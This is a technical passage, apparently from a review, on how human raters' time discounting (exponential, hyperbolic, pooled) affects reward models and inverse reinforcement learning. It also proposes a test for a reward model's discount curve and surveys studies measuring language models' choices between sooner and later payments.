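The rater's γ is hard to copy. Nobody can observe it directly, and Knox and colleagues add that people do not typically discount exponentially. They are therefore sceptical of fixing any γ below 1 in advance, except for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work. They mostly assumed γ = 1 themselves, although the coin example shows that this is also an assumption about the rater. As an alternative, they suggest approximating hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential discounters, a technique from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They call all of this guidance speculative because the topic lacked a rigorous treatment and they did not attempt one.

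### A model that cannot see the delay

In the coin example the charge always came later, so one wrong reward could explain every label. Labels collected at several delays are harder to fit with a single reward, and what the model learns from them depends on whether its input includes the delay.

Consider an illustration with invented percentages. Raters choose between a smaller, sooner benefit and a larger, later one. They pick the later option 20% of the time when the sooner one is near, and 70% of the time when both are far away. Let q be the share of near pairs in the training data. Across all the labels, raters pick the later option at a rate of

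0.2q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.5q.

A model that cannot see the delay has to give the same pair of scores in every case. Its average penalty is lowest when the probability it predicts equals the overall rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score of the later option minus that of the sooner one is therefore

logit(0.7 − 0.5q)/b, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of near pairs, q | Later option chosen overall | Fitted score gap, with b = 1 |
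|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 1 | 20% | −1.39 |

The gap changes sign at q = 0.4. The raters behave identically in every row, and only the mix of questions differs. Training a policy can exaggerate a small gap, so the policy could end up recommending the later option to everyone if q were 0.35 and to no one if q were 0.45. If a developer collected homework requests mainly on the night before the deadline, the assistant could learn to always give the solution, whereas requests collected at the start of term could teach it to always give hints.

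The model may ignore delay because the request gives no dates, or because it never learned to use them. If it can use them, it can reproduce the reversal, with a score gap of −1.39/b for near pairs and 0.85/b for far ones. Training pushes the model towards this result because it lowers the average penalty, which falls from 0.69 to 0.57 at q = 0.4. Always choosing the higher-scored option would then match 74% of the labels instead of 50%.

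Marklund and Van Roy reach a related result without any change in the rater's impatience. They consider raters who take the end state into account and a learner that only sums rewards. In their example, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, so the second is better in itself. But if the first leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth −1, the rater compares 1 with −0.5. With b = 1, the rater then picks the worse action 82% of the time, but picks the better one 62% of the time when both actions lead to the same state. If the data contain only these two kinds of pair, the learner ranks the actions wrongly once more than about 28% of pairs have different end states. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this problem can arise even when the rater's expectations are correct.

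### Consistent raters who look hyperbolic together

Pooling can also create an apparent inconsistency that no individual rater has. Suppose one rater discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per period and another with γ = 0.5. The table gives the weight each rater puts on a delayed reward, the average of the two weights, and two curves for comparison.

| Delay in periods | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | Average | Exponential, γ = 0.7 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.43 |
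|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

After one period the average weight is 0.70. A single exponential discounter with that weight would assign 0.49 after two periods, but the average is 0.53, and it stays close to the hyperbola from then on. The impatient rater's weights soon shrink to almost nothing, so the patient rater's weights mostly determine the average at long delays. The same arithmetic allows a mixture of exponential discounters to approximate a hyperbola.

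The preference implied by the average can even reverse. On average, $75 now is worth $75 and $100 one period later is worth $70. When both are delayed by two more periods, they are worth about $40 and $43. Neither rater would switch, since the patient one prefers the $100 in both cases and the impatient one prefers the $75.

A reward model, however, learns from choices, not average values. If both raters always chose the option they valued more, the $100 would get half the labels at each distance, and there would be no reversal to learn. Noisy choices can produce one. If both raters follow the logistic rule with b = 0.1 per dollar of present value, the patient rater picks the $100 82% of the time when the $75 is immediate and 77% of the time when it is two periods away. The impatient rater's rate rises from 8% to 35%, because both sums are worth so little at a distance that the choice becomes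 closer to a coin toss. In the pooled labels, the share for the $100 rises from 45% to 56%.

The result depends on noise affecting choices more as present values shrink. If both raters' choices stayed equally reliable at every distance, the pooled share would remain at 45%. Developers usually pool raters' labels, and a reward model that is sensitive to dates would fit the rise from 45% to 56% as if it were one person's reversal. Recording who gave each label would expose the mistake in this example, because neither rater's own share crosses 50%.

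## What can be inferred from time-inconsistent choices

A developer who has recorded one rater's choices at many delays still has to work out what the rater values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. IRL methods use observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Most IRL results concern people or simulated agents who take actions, but fitting a reward model to comparisons raises a version of the same problem.

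### Why the learner needs a model of the chooser

A learner can infer rewards from actions only if it assumes something about how the person chooses. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes good planning might wrongly conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it, while one that assumes hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

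Most IRL methods assume that people usually, but not always, take the better action. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(b × value). With two actions, this is the logistic rule that reward models use. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that the best later behaviour would earn. Nearly all IRL methods assume that this discounting is exponential.

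A person's rewards can't be inferred from their choices without some such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if the rewards and the person's way of choosing are both unknown, any rewards can explain any behaviour. As Shah and colleagues retell the proof, any rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly if we suppose that the person ignores those rewards and always does exactly what the learner observed. In a less contrived case, someone who minimises a set of rewards acts just like someone who maximises the same rewards with their signs reversed. Reward models have this ambiguity too, because reversing the sign of b and of every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Developers rule it out by assuming that b is positive.

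### An unused gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what a learner can infer about a person whose discounting is not exponential. In their main example, a person either buys a gym membership or goes home. After buying it, they either exercise, which brings a benefit one step later, or go home. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

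At the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Going home is worth 0 at both points. The person therefore wants to buy the membership and use it, but no longer wants to use it after buying it. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, which deal with this conflict differently:

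- A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and wrongly expects to follow it. It buys the membership, goes home and has wasted 1 point.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices. It expects to go home after buying, which makes buying worth −1, so it goes straight home.

An exponential discounter has no such conflict, as the algebra for two dated rewards showed. Buying the membership requires a γ above about 0.59 and using it requires one above about 0.53, so anyone patient enough to buy it is patient enough to use it. Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions coincide under exponential discounting. They don't try to settle which of the three best describes people.

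### One pattern of behaviour, three sets of rewards

Suppose a learner watches a naive person make these choices many times. The learner knows that the person discounts by 1/(1 + t) and follows the Boltzmann rule with b = 1. The person buys the membership 73% of the time and, after buying it, exercises 27% of the time.

These percentages depend only on the differences in value between the actions available at each point, and many sets of rewards give the same differences. The table compares the rewards in Skalse and Abate's example with two alternatives made up for illustration. Going straight home is worth 0 in all three.

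| | Original example | Person likes owning a membership | Person likes joining but hates being at the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −56 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Advantage of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising, after buying | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy, then go home | Don't buy |

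Further observation could not distinguish the three, because they predict the same percentages. But a system that planned for this person without discounting would act differently in each case.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any rewards and for all three kinds of agent, other rewards exist that produce the same behaviour but have a different best plan under exponential discounting with a given γ. This holds if the person's weight on the next step, d(1), differs from γ and the person's actions make at least one situation, other than the end of the episode, more or less likely. Nearly every environment meets the second condition.

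The last column of the table illustrates the proof, which adds x points for entering a situation and subtracts x/d(1) points from every action available there. Here x is 20 and d(1) is 1/2, so buying gains 20 points, while exercising and going home from the gym each lose 40. A person deciding whether to buy discounts the loss of 40 to 20, which cancels the gain. A person already at the gym loses 40 points either way, so that choice doesn't change either. But a planner that doesn't discount counts a gain of 20 and a loss of 40, and the value of the full plan falls from +13 to −7. For any planner whose weight on the next step differs from the person's, the gain and loss don't cancel, so a large enough x, positive or negative, will change its best plan.

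Two discount functions may also agree on the next step and differ later. Skalse and Abate construct an environment in which one action ends the episode at once and the other leads down a corridor. They add x points to the immediate option and x/d(t) points to a reward t steps along the corridor, where d(t) is the weight the person gives to a reward t steps away. This raises the value of both options by x for the person, but by different amounts for a planner with a different weight at t.

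The proofs assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, since a hyperbolic discounter's total discounted reward could otherwise be infinite. They also assume that choices follow a Boltzmann model and that the learner is given the discount function. If the learner also had to estimate this function, there would be more ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate's proof requires only that the person and the planner discount differently, so the result also covers two exponential discounters with different rates, although they present it as a limit on learning from people who don't discount exponentially. For example, behaviour produced with γ = 0.9 doesn't identify the best plan for γ = 0.99. If the person discounts exponentially, a developer can avoid the problem by giving the system the person's own γ, as Knox and colleagues suggest. If the person discounts hyperbolically, a developer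 who copies the discount function must also choose among the three agents, and a naive system would keep buying memberships and not using them.

The theorem shows that behaviour in one environment can't rule out the wrong rewards, not that a learner will settle on them. Few people would believe in a 40-point penalty for going home from a gym, and a learner could exclude it by assuming that going home is worth the same from anywhere. That assumption would not exclude the rewards in the middle column, which describe someone who likes having a membership and mildly dislikes exercise.

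### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, calculate how probable each explanation is when several may fit the same choices. In their examples, a person walks through a small grid of streets to get lunch. Each restaurant gives some enjoyment on arrival and some afterwards, so a donut can be tempting at close range even if a vegetarian meal is better overall. Their program compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, values of k and levels of noise. The combinations also vary in whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether the person is naive or sophisticated. The program starts with all values within set limits equally likely, then updates the probabilities using the observed route.

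One imaginary walker, Alice, takes the shortest path toward the vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A closer branch of the same store was available, so a simple wish for donuts doesn't explain her route. The program infers that Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts. A second walker, Beth, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store, as a sophisticated agent would. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation is that she wanted noodles and may not have known it was closed.

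In a third example, the program observes one person's three lunches, two at the donut store and one at the cafe. It assigns a probability of 59% (±5 points) to the person preferring the cafe. A program that ignores time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. 120 participants, who knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the cafe before, rated ready-made explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Another 71 participants, who didn't have that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Of 50 participants who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

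This is modest support for the program. The 54% had a margin of error of seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The walkers were imaginary, so the experiments could only test whether the program's inferences match people's, not whether it finds anyone's true preferences. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard. Their program also avoids much of the ambiguity by assuming that rewards occur only at restaurants, which rules out a bonus for entering a street combined with a penalty for leaving it.

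Alice's case and the gym example both show that an inconsistent person can reveal more than a consistent one. Suppose a learner at the gym example knows the two costs but not the benefit, and the person chooses without noise. If a naive person buys the membership, the full plan must have looked worthwhile, so the benefit is worth more than 27 points. If the person then goes home, the benefit is worth less than 32. A person who doesn't discount would buy the membership and use it, which shows only that the benefit is worth more than 17.

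Chan, Critch and Dragan argue for this possibility in *Irrationality can help reward inference*, but the learner has to model the irrationality correctly. Chan and colleagues tested many models of choice from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). In the gym example, a learner that mistook the naive person for a patient one would have to treat the unused membership as noise or conclude that the person likes owning it.

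### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's way of choosing from data, whereas Evans and colleagues had to list the person's possible biases in advance. They simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven good or bad squares, and trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions. To get around the impossibility proof, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid, and tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards but started from a network trained to imitate perfect planning.

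They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. For naive hyperbolic discounters with noisy choices, the version with known rewards reached 98.5%, while a learner that assumed noise but no bias reached 77%. Two variants without known rewards reached 76% and 83%. For these demonstrators, learning the bias clearly helped only when the learner had true rewards to learn it from. Averaged over all 12 kinds of demonstrator, the variants without known rewards reached 85% and 86%, somewhat better than the 80% reached by the learner that assumed noise but no bias.

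When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the learned neural-network planners recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning formula. Shah and colleagues conclude that an approach between fixed assumptions and pure learning is needed for the foreseeable future.

When they trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from near-perfect planning, the learner recovered less than 3% of the available reward. Yet it predicted what demonstrators would do on new grids better than the other methods did. For naive discounters without noise, it predicted 71% of moves, while the next best method predicted 62%. A reward model's accuracy on labels it has not seen is therefore weak evidence that it has captured what the raters value.

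### When the rewards are known

The problem is much easier if the learner knows the rewards and only has to find the discount function. Psychologists who ask people to choose between sums of money are in this position. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the approach to decisions that affect one another. In one of their two simulated tasks, a subject keeps deciding whether to spend income now or invest it for later interest. The learner records when the subject switches. The two actions must be equally good at that moment, as at an indifference point, so the learner looks for discount parameters that make their values equal at every recorded switch. Schultheis and colleagues added noise to the switching times, and the best fit was still close to the true parameters in both tasks. They did not test the method on people.

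Schultheis and colleagues' simulated subject is resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense, because it measures every delay from the start of the task. Its discount rate falls as the task goes on, so it spends first and invests later. They call this a preference reversal, but the subject could have planned the switch from the beginning. It also becomes more patient with time, whereas Kirby and Herrnstein's subjects became less patient as the rewards got closer. To recover a naive person's discount function, the learner would need a model that measures delays from the present.

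*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) uses data closer to a rater's labels. A person sees two plans, each with a stated payoff in each of T periods, and picks one. How many such choices a learner needs depends on how flexible the discount function is. Chase and Prasad measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the model could produce every possible pattern of answers. If the discount function can follow any decreasing curve, the VC dimension is about T. For exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it grows only with the logarithm of T.

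Under exponential discounting, the difference in value between two plans over T periods is a polynomial in the discount factor, so it equals zero for at most T − 1 values of that factor. The person's choice between the plans can change only at those values. With n such questions, varying the discount factor can therefore produce at most n(T − 1) + 1 of the 2^n possible patterns of answers. For daily payoffs over a year, 13 questions allow at most 4,733 of the 8,192 patterns, so the VC dimension is at most 12. With unrestricted decreasing weights, the VC dimension is at least 364.

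A learner that can choose its own questions does even better, because each answer can halve the range in which the discount factor may lie. Ten questions can therefore narrow the range about a thousandfold. This assumes that the person always answers consistently, but raters in the repeat test agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. A single mistaken answer could send the search into the wrong half of the range.

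### From actions to paired comparisons

None of these studies used people's comparisons of chatbot answers, so it takes some argument to apply them to reward models.

The difference between naive and sophisticated agents matters when an answer advises someone to begin a plan, even though the rater makes only one choice and has no later step at which to abandon the plan. Suppose one answer recommends joining the gym and another recommends not joining, and the rater values the outcomes as in the original example. A rater who assumes that the user will exercise values joining at +1 and, with b = 1, picks that answer 73% of the time. A rater who expects the user to give up values joining at −1 and picks it 27% of the time. The two raters have the same rewards and discount function and differ only in their forecast of what the user will do.

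The identifiability result doesn't directly apply to reward models that score short clips, because a developer can pair moments that nobody would have to choose between in real life. In the gym example, a developer could ask raters to compare a clip of someone enjoying the later benefit with a clip of someone going straight home. The benefit scores 30 points higher in the first and third columns of the table, but the two clips score the same in the second. Comparing going home from the gym with going straight home then distinguishes the first column from the third. The two clips in each pair end in the same place, so these comparisons would work even with raters who consider what happens after a clip.

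A clip of someone buying a membership would be less useful if raters look ahead, as people did in the delivery van experiment. The purchase alone is worth −1, 1 or 19, depending on the column. But a naive rater who adds the discounted future rewards gets 1 in every column, so the rating can't distinguish between them.

The ambiguity also affects reward models that score whole answers. The student's request for homework help has the same structure as Skalse and Abate's corridor, since the full solution gives a free evening now and hints give an exam benefit three weeks later. A rater with k = 0.2 per day gives the exam benefit a weight of 1/5.2. Suppose one such rater values the evening at 1 point and the exam benefit at 0, while another values them at 3 and 10.4 points. The first prefers the full solution by 1 point, and so does the second, because 3 − 10.4/5.2 = 1. The two raters give the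 same labels, and knowing k doesn't help to tell them apart. Without discounting, the first would still choose the solution, but the second would choose the hints.

This does no harm if the developer only wants to reproduce the raters' judgements, because the score already includes their discounting, but it is a problem if the developer tries to remove present bias from the scores. Moving the exam to the day after the homework night would distinguish the two raters, as in the earlier test for steep discounting.

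The kind of joint inference Evans and colleagues attempted would also need labels at more than one delay. Alice's route showed where she was going before the donut store tempted her, but a single label doesn't record an earlier intention in this way.

If the discount rate k is known, two labels that look inconsistent can be quite informative. The hyperbolic rater who picks the hints for next month but the full solution for tonight must value the exam benefit at 1.6 to 5.2 times the free evening. If a rater doesn't discount and picks the hints both times, we learn only that they value the exam benefit more than the evening.

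Finding k is difficult. Chase and Prasad show that a learner can estimate it from few comparisons, but only when the payoffs are stated as numbers, and chatbot answers rarely include a numerical value for an exam benefit. A developer could ask each rater a separate set of questions about money and apply the resulting k to the homework labels. This assumes that people discount exam results as they discount money, which is doubtful because they seem to discount even small and large sums of money at different rates. An error in k would shift both limits on what the exam is worth to the rater.

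## Measuring discounting in trained models, and what the tests show

Nobody appears to have published a discount curve for a standalone reward model. Researchers have instead asked language models to choose between sooner and later rewards, and the answers imply annual discount rates from about 4% to several hundred per cent. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because a language model's choices also reflect its pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against conflating a reward model with the values of the language model it helps to train.

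Anyone who can see a reward model's scores could run a direct test.

### A test for a reward model

Suppose a user asks whether to take $63 today or $100 in 12 months. One reply recommends the $63 and the other recommends waiting. The tester has the reward model score both replies, then subtracts the score for "take the $63" from the score for "wait". A positive gap means that the reward model favours waiting. The full test has five steps:

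1. Keep the $100 in 12 months fixed, change the immediate amount in small steps, and compute the gap for each amount.
2. Find the indifference point, where the gap is zero, and divide it by 100 to get the weight d(12).
3. Repeat the first two steps for other delays, from one month to several years.
4. Fit the exponential, hyperbolic and β, δ functions to the weights.
5. Choose a pair for which the gap is negative, add the same delay to both payments, and see whether the gap becomes positive.

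The last step is needed because a curve fitted to immediate payments can predict a reversal but can't confirm it. With k = 0.05 per month, $100 in 12 months is worth $62.50, which is less than $70 today. If both payments are delayed by another 24 months, the $70 is worth about $31.80 and the $100 about $35.70, so "wait" should score higher. The predicted preference reverses once the $70 is more than eight months away.

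We could infer more from a sign change in a reward model than from one in a person. Halevy's experiment showed that a person who switches in one sitting may still stick to their plans. But a reward model that isn't retrained gives the same text the same score next month, so time invariance holds automatically as long as the request states delays and not calendar dates. A failure of stationarity then implies a failure of time consistency. The model would score "wait" higher when a user asks about the two payments 24 months ahead, but "take the $70" higher when the same user asks again on the day the $70 is due.

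The tester should compare only replies to the same request. Training compares scores only within a request, so adding three points to every answer about a 12-month delay, and nothing to answers about a 60-month delay, would leave the penalty unchanged. That alone might make "Wait" score higher at 12 months than at 60. The extra points cancel when the tester subtracts the score of one reply from that of another reply to the same request.

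Even gap sizes are hard to compare across requests. Raters may choose more reliably when the delay is short, and the reward model would then learn larger gaps for short delays. A gap of zero means the same thing on every scale, so the test uses the point where the gap crosses zero.

The gap may cross zero several times or not at all, because a neural network can treat round sums such as $60 differently from $61. The tester should score a range of amounts and report how often the gap doesn't cross zero exactly once. Leaving out those cases would make the reward model look more coherent than it is.

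The arithmetic is easy with money, but raters may judge financial advice by market interest rates instead of their own patience. As a check, a tester could add to the homework request the number of marks the hints would add to the exam result, then raise that number until the reward model scored the hints and the full solution the same. If four marks are enough when the exam is tomorrow and 12 are needed when it is three weeks away, a mark in three weeks carries a third of the weight of a mark tomorrow, assuming that 12 marks are worth three times as much as four.

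### Fitting the curves

Suppose the test finds that $100 is worth $95, $77, $63 and $25 after 1, 6, 12 and 60 months. For an indifference point X at a delay of t months, the hyperbolic formula gives

k = (100/X − 1)/t,

and the exponential formula gives a monthly loss of

1 − (X/100)^(1/t).

If one of the formulas is right, its number should be the same at every delay.

| Delay in months | Indifference point | Implied k | Implied monthly loss | Exponential matched at 12 months |
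|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | 0.053 | 5.0% | $96 |
| 6 | $77 | 0.050 | 4.3% | $79 |
| 12 | $63 | 0.049 | 3.8% | $63 |
| 60 | $25 | 0.050 | 2.3% | $10 |

The implied k stays close to 0.05, varying slightly because the amounts are in whole dollars. The implied monthly loss falls by more than half, so no single exponential can fit all four points. The closest exponential by least squares loses about 3% a month and predicts $97, $83, $69 and $16.

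Most of the evidence comes from the 60-month delay. Up to 12 months, the hyperbola and the matched exponential differ by about $2 at most, and a small change in wording could easily move an indifference point that far. At 60 months, they differ by $15. A β, δ curve through the points at 1 and 12 months also predicts about $10 at 60 months, so the long delay distinguishes it from the hyperbola. The request should say that the later payment is guaranteed and adjusted for inflation, since doubts about either also grow over five years.

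### Separating time from wording

The two replies differ in wording as well as timing. "Wait for the $100" may score higher because it sounds prudent, or "take the $63" because it sounds decisive. Suppose the gap between their scores is proportional to the difference in present value, plus a fixed bonus or penalty from wording alone. Even a modest penalty on the reply that recommends waiting can look like present bias.

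A reward model might discount exponentially, as in the last column of the table, but also penalise the word "wait" by the equivalent of $10 in present value. Its indifference points would then fall to about $86, $69, $53 and zero. It would appear to discount by 14% for the first month of delay and by about 4% for each of the next five.

A bonus for "wait" can create a false reversal, in which a reward model's preference changes even though its discounting is consistent. Without the bonus, this model would favour $70 today over $100 in 12 months by $7.50, so a $5 bonus is too small to change its preference. When both payments are 24 months later, the difference in present value shrinks to about $2.90, and the same bonus makes the model favour the $100.

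Asking about a one-day wait that starts a year from now helps to detect both problems. The tester offers a choice between some amount in 12 months and $100 one day later. Neither payment is immediate, so present bias should have no effect, and the indifference point should be almost exactly $100. The $10 penalty for "wait" would instead lower it to about $84, because payments a year away are discounted and the penalty is not.

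Other differences between the replies need similar checks:

- Both replies should be the same length and give equally detailed reasons, since raters may prefer the fuller explanation whatever it recommends.
- The tester should use several phrasings, such as "choose the later payment" as well as "wait", and report how far the indifference points move.
- The request should list the sooner payment first in half of the tests and second in the other half. The reward model scores each reply separately, but it also reads the request, so the order could still matter.

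Averaging over the two orders can hide a bias toward one position. A model that always picks the first option will pick each payment half the time across both orders, at every amount, which looks like indifference. The tester should therefore also report the results for each order separately.

### What language models choose

Two earlier studies put such questions to older language models. Goli and Singh's *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) studied how the language of the question, such as German or Mandarin, affects a model's choices, according to *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026). *LLM economicus* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) compared models with people and tried several ways of prompting.

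Mazeika and colleagues measured the shape of models' discount curves. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find M, the multiple of $1,000 at which the model was equally likely to pick either option, and used 1/M as the discount weight. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a hyperbola fitted these weights closely and an exponential fitted them poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have weights that fitted a hyperbola better and an exponential worse.

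This experiment is the closest published counterpart to the curve-fitting part of the reward model test, but it has limitations. It could not show a preference reversal because the sooner payment was always immediate. Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent discount curves out of the main analysis, so the trend covers only the remaining models. 1/M is the weight on time only if $2,000 is worth twice as much to the model as $1,000.

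Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because hyperbolic curves flatten at long delays. But a curve can flatten at a low value. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month leaves less than 2% of a reward's value after 60 months, while an exponential that loses 0.5% a month leaves 74%.

Fish and colleagues measured how steeply models discount delayed money. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and asked it to explain its choice. They tested 240 combinations of delay and amount, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options in half of the runs. They then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

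Across 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With continuous compounding, $100 today is worth about the same as $121 in five years at the lower rate and $177 at the higher one. Fish and colleagues also gave each model a reliability score, which would be 1 if every choice fitted a single rate and about 0.5 if the model always picked the first option. The scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models.

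In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, and the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Difficulty with the calculation, which Enke and colleagues linked to apparently hyperbolic choices in people, therefore probably does not explain these rates. Adding any of 36 names for the user had no significant effect on the rates in six models, where the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation.

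A single best-fitting rate doesn't show whether the curve is exponential. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was more impatient over one month than over longer delays, as a hyperbolic or present-biased chooser would be. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may instead have allowed for the trouble of arranging a later payment. A fixed cost of $1 would have this effect because it adds about 12 percentage points to an annual rate measured over one month but at most 0.2 points over five years.

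Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a stranger pattern in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. They varied the delay between two payments and the premium, the fraction by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. They then modelled the probability of choosing the later payment as

logistic(u + v × delay + w × premium).

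Someone who discounts the future needs a larger premium for a longer wait, but in the fitted model for Qwen3-4B, the premium fell as the wait grew. For the version with eight billion parameters, the premium rose with the wait, as expected, although the model discounted only weakly over short delays.

This method cannot compare a hyperbola with an exponential, because its formula nearly builds in a hyperbola. The chooser is indifferent when the sum inside the logistic function is zero, so the required premium is −(u + v × delay)/w, which is linear in the delay. If u = 0, the weight on the later payment, 1/(1 + premium), equals 1/(1 + k × delay), with k = −v/w. For Qwen3-4B, k would be negative. The formula also uses only the delay between the payments, so it would not detect any effect of moving both payments into the future.

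In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured discounting with a 27-question test written for people. They estimated the discount rate k at less than 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a four-billion-parameter model but made an eight-billion-parameter model more patient.

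Another test measured whether models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some requests set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. On those requests, a version of Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. The split was nearly even because the model's choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

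Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed stable when the researchers swapped the order. A stable preference about money and dates therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can reason about them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the deadline test to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that could arrive by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models, however, relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

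### A model that imitated a typical person

A language model that answers a question about sooner and later payments may be predicting what a person would say. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and a payment in four weeks. The later payment was always 20 cents, while the sooner one fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to name the question at which it would switch to the later payment.

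DeepSeek's model named question 7. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had simulated a likely human response, citing research on hyperbolic discounting. When they gave it the list again, it named question 5 and explained that both answers fell within the usual human range. Alibaba's Qwen3 changed its answer from question 5 to question 4 and gave a similar explanation. Google's Gemini also described its answer as a hypothetical example of how people typically respond.

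These explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers, since each model wrote its explanation afterwards. DeepSeek's also describes the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. Still, the explanation shows that DeepSeek could describe the experiment and its usual result, so it could have produced a human-looking discount curve without applying a discount rate of its own.

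The instructions also changed the results. Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. DeepSeek's reasoning model and xAI's Grok-3 mini discounted much less steeply when told to be future-oriented, and the difference between conditions was close to the largest that the list allows. The other ten did not. Some, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply in that condition, and Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. The two models that followed the instruction also made patient choices when told to act as an AI assistant, and impatient ones when told to imagine being a person in a national disaster.

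### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they offered, what they asked the model to do and what they measured.

| Study | Offer | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now or $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months | Choose one option | A hyperbola closely fits GPT-4o |
| Fish and colleagues | $100 now or up to $250 after one month to five years | Choose for a user and give reasons | 3.8% to 11.4% a year across 16 models |
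| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | A 27-question test written for people | Choose one option | k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 13 to 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks | Name the switching point | DeepSeek switches at question 7, then at question 5 |
| Tak and colleagues | Various delays and premiums | Choose after reasoning | Qwen3-4B needs a smaller premium for a longer delay |

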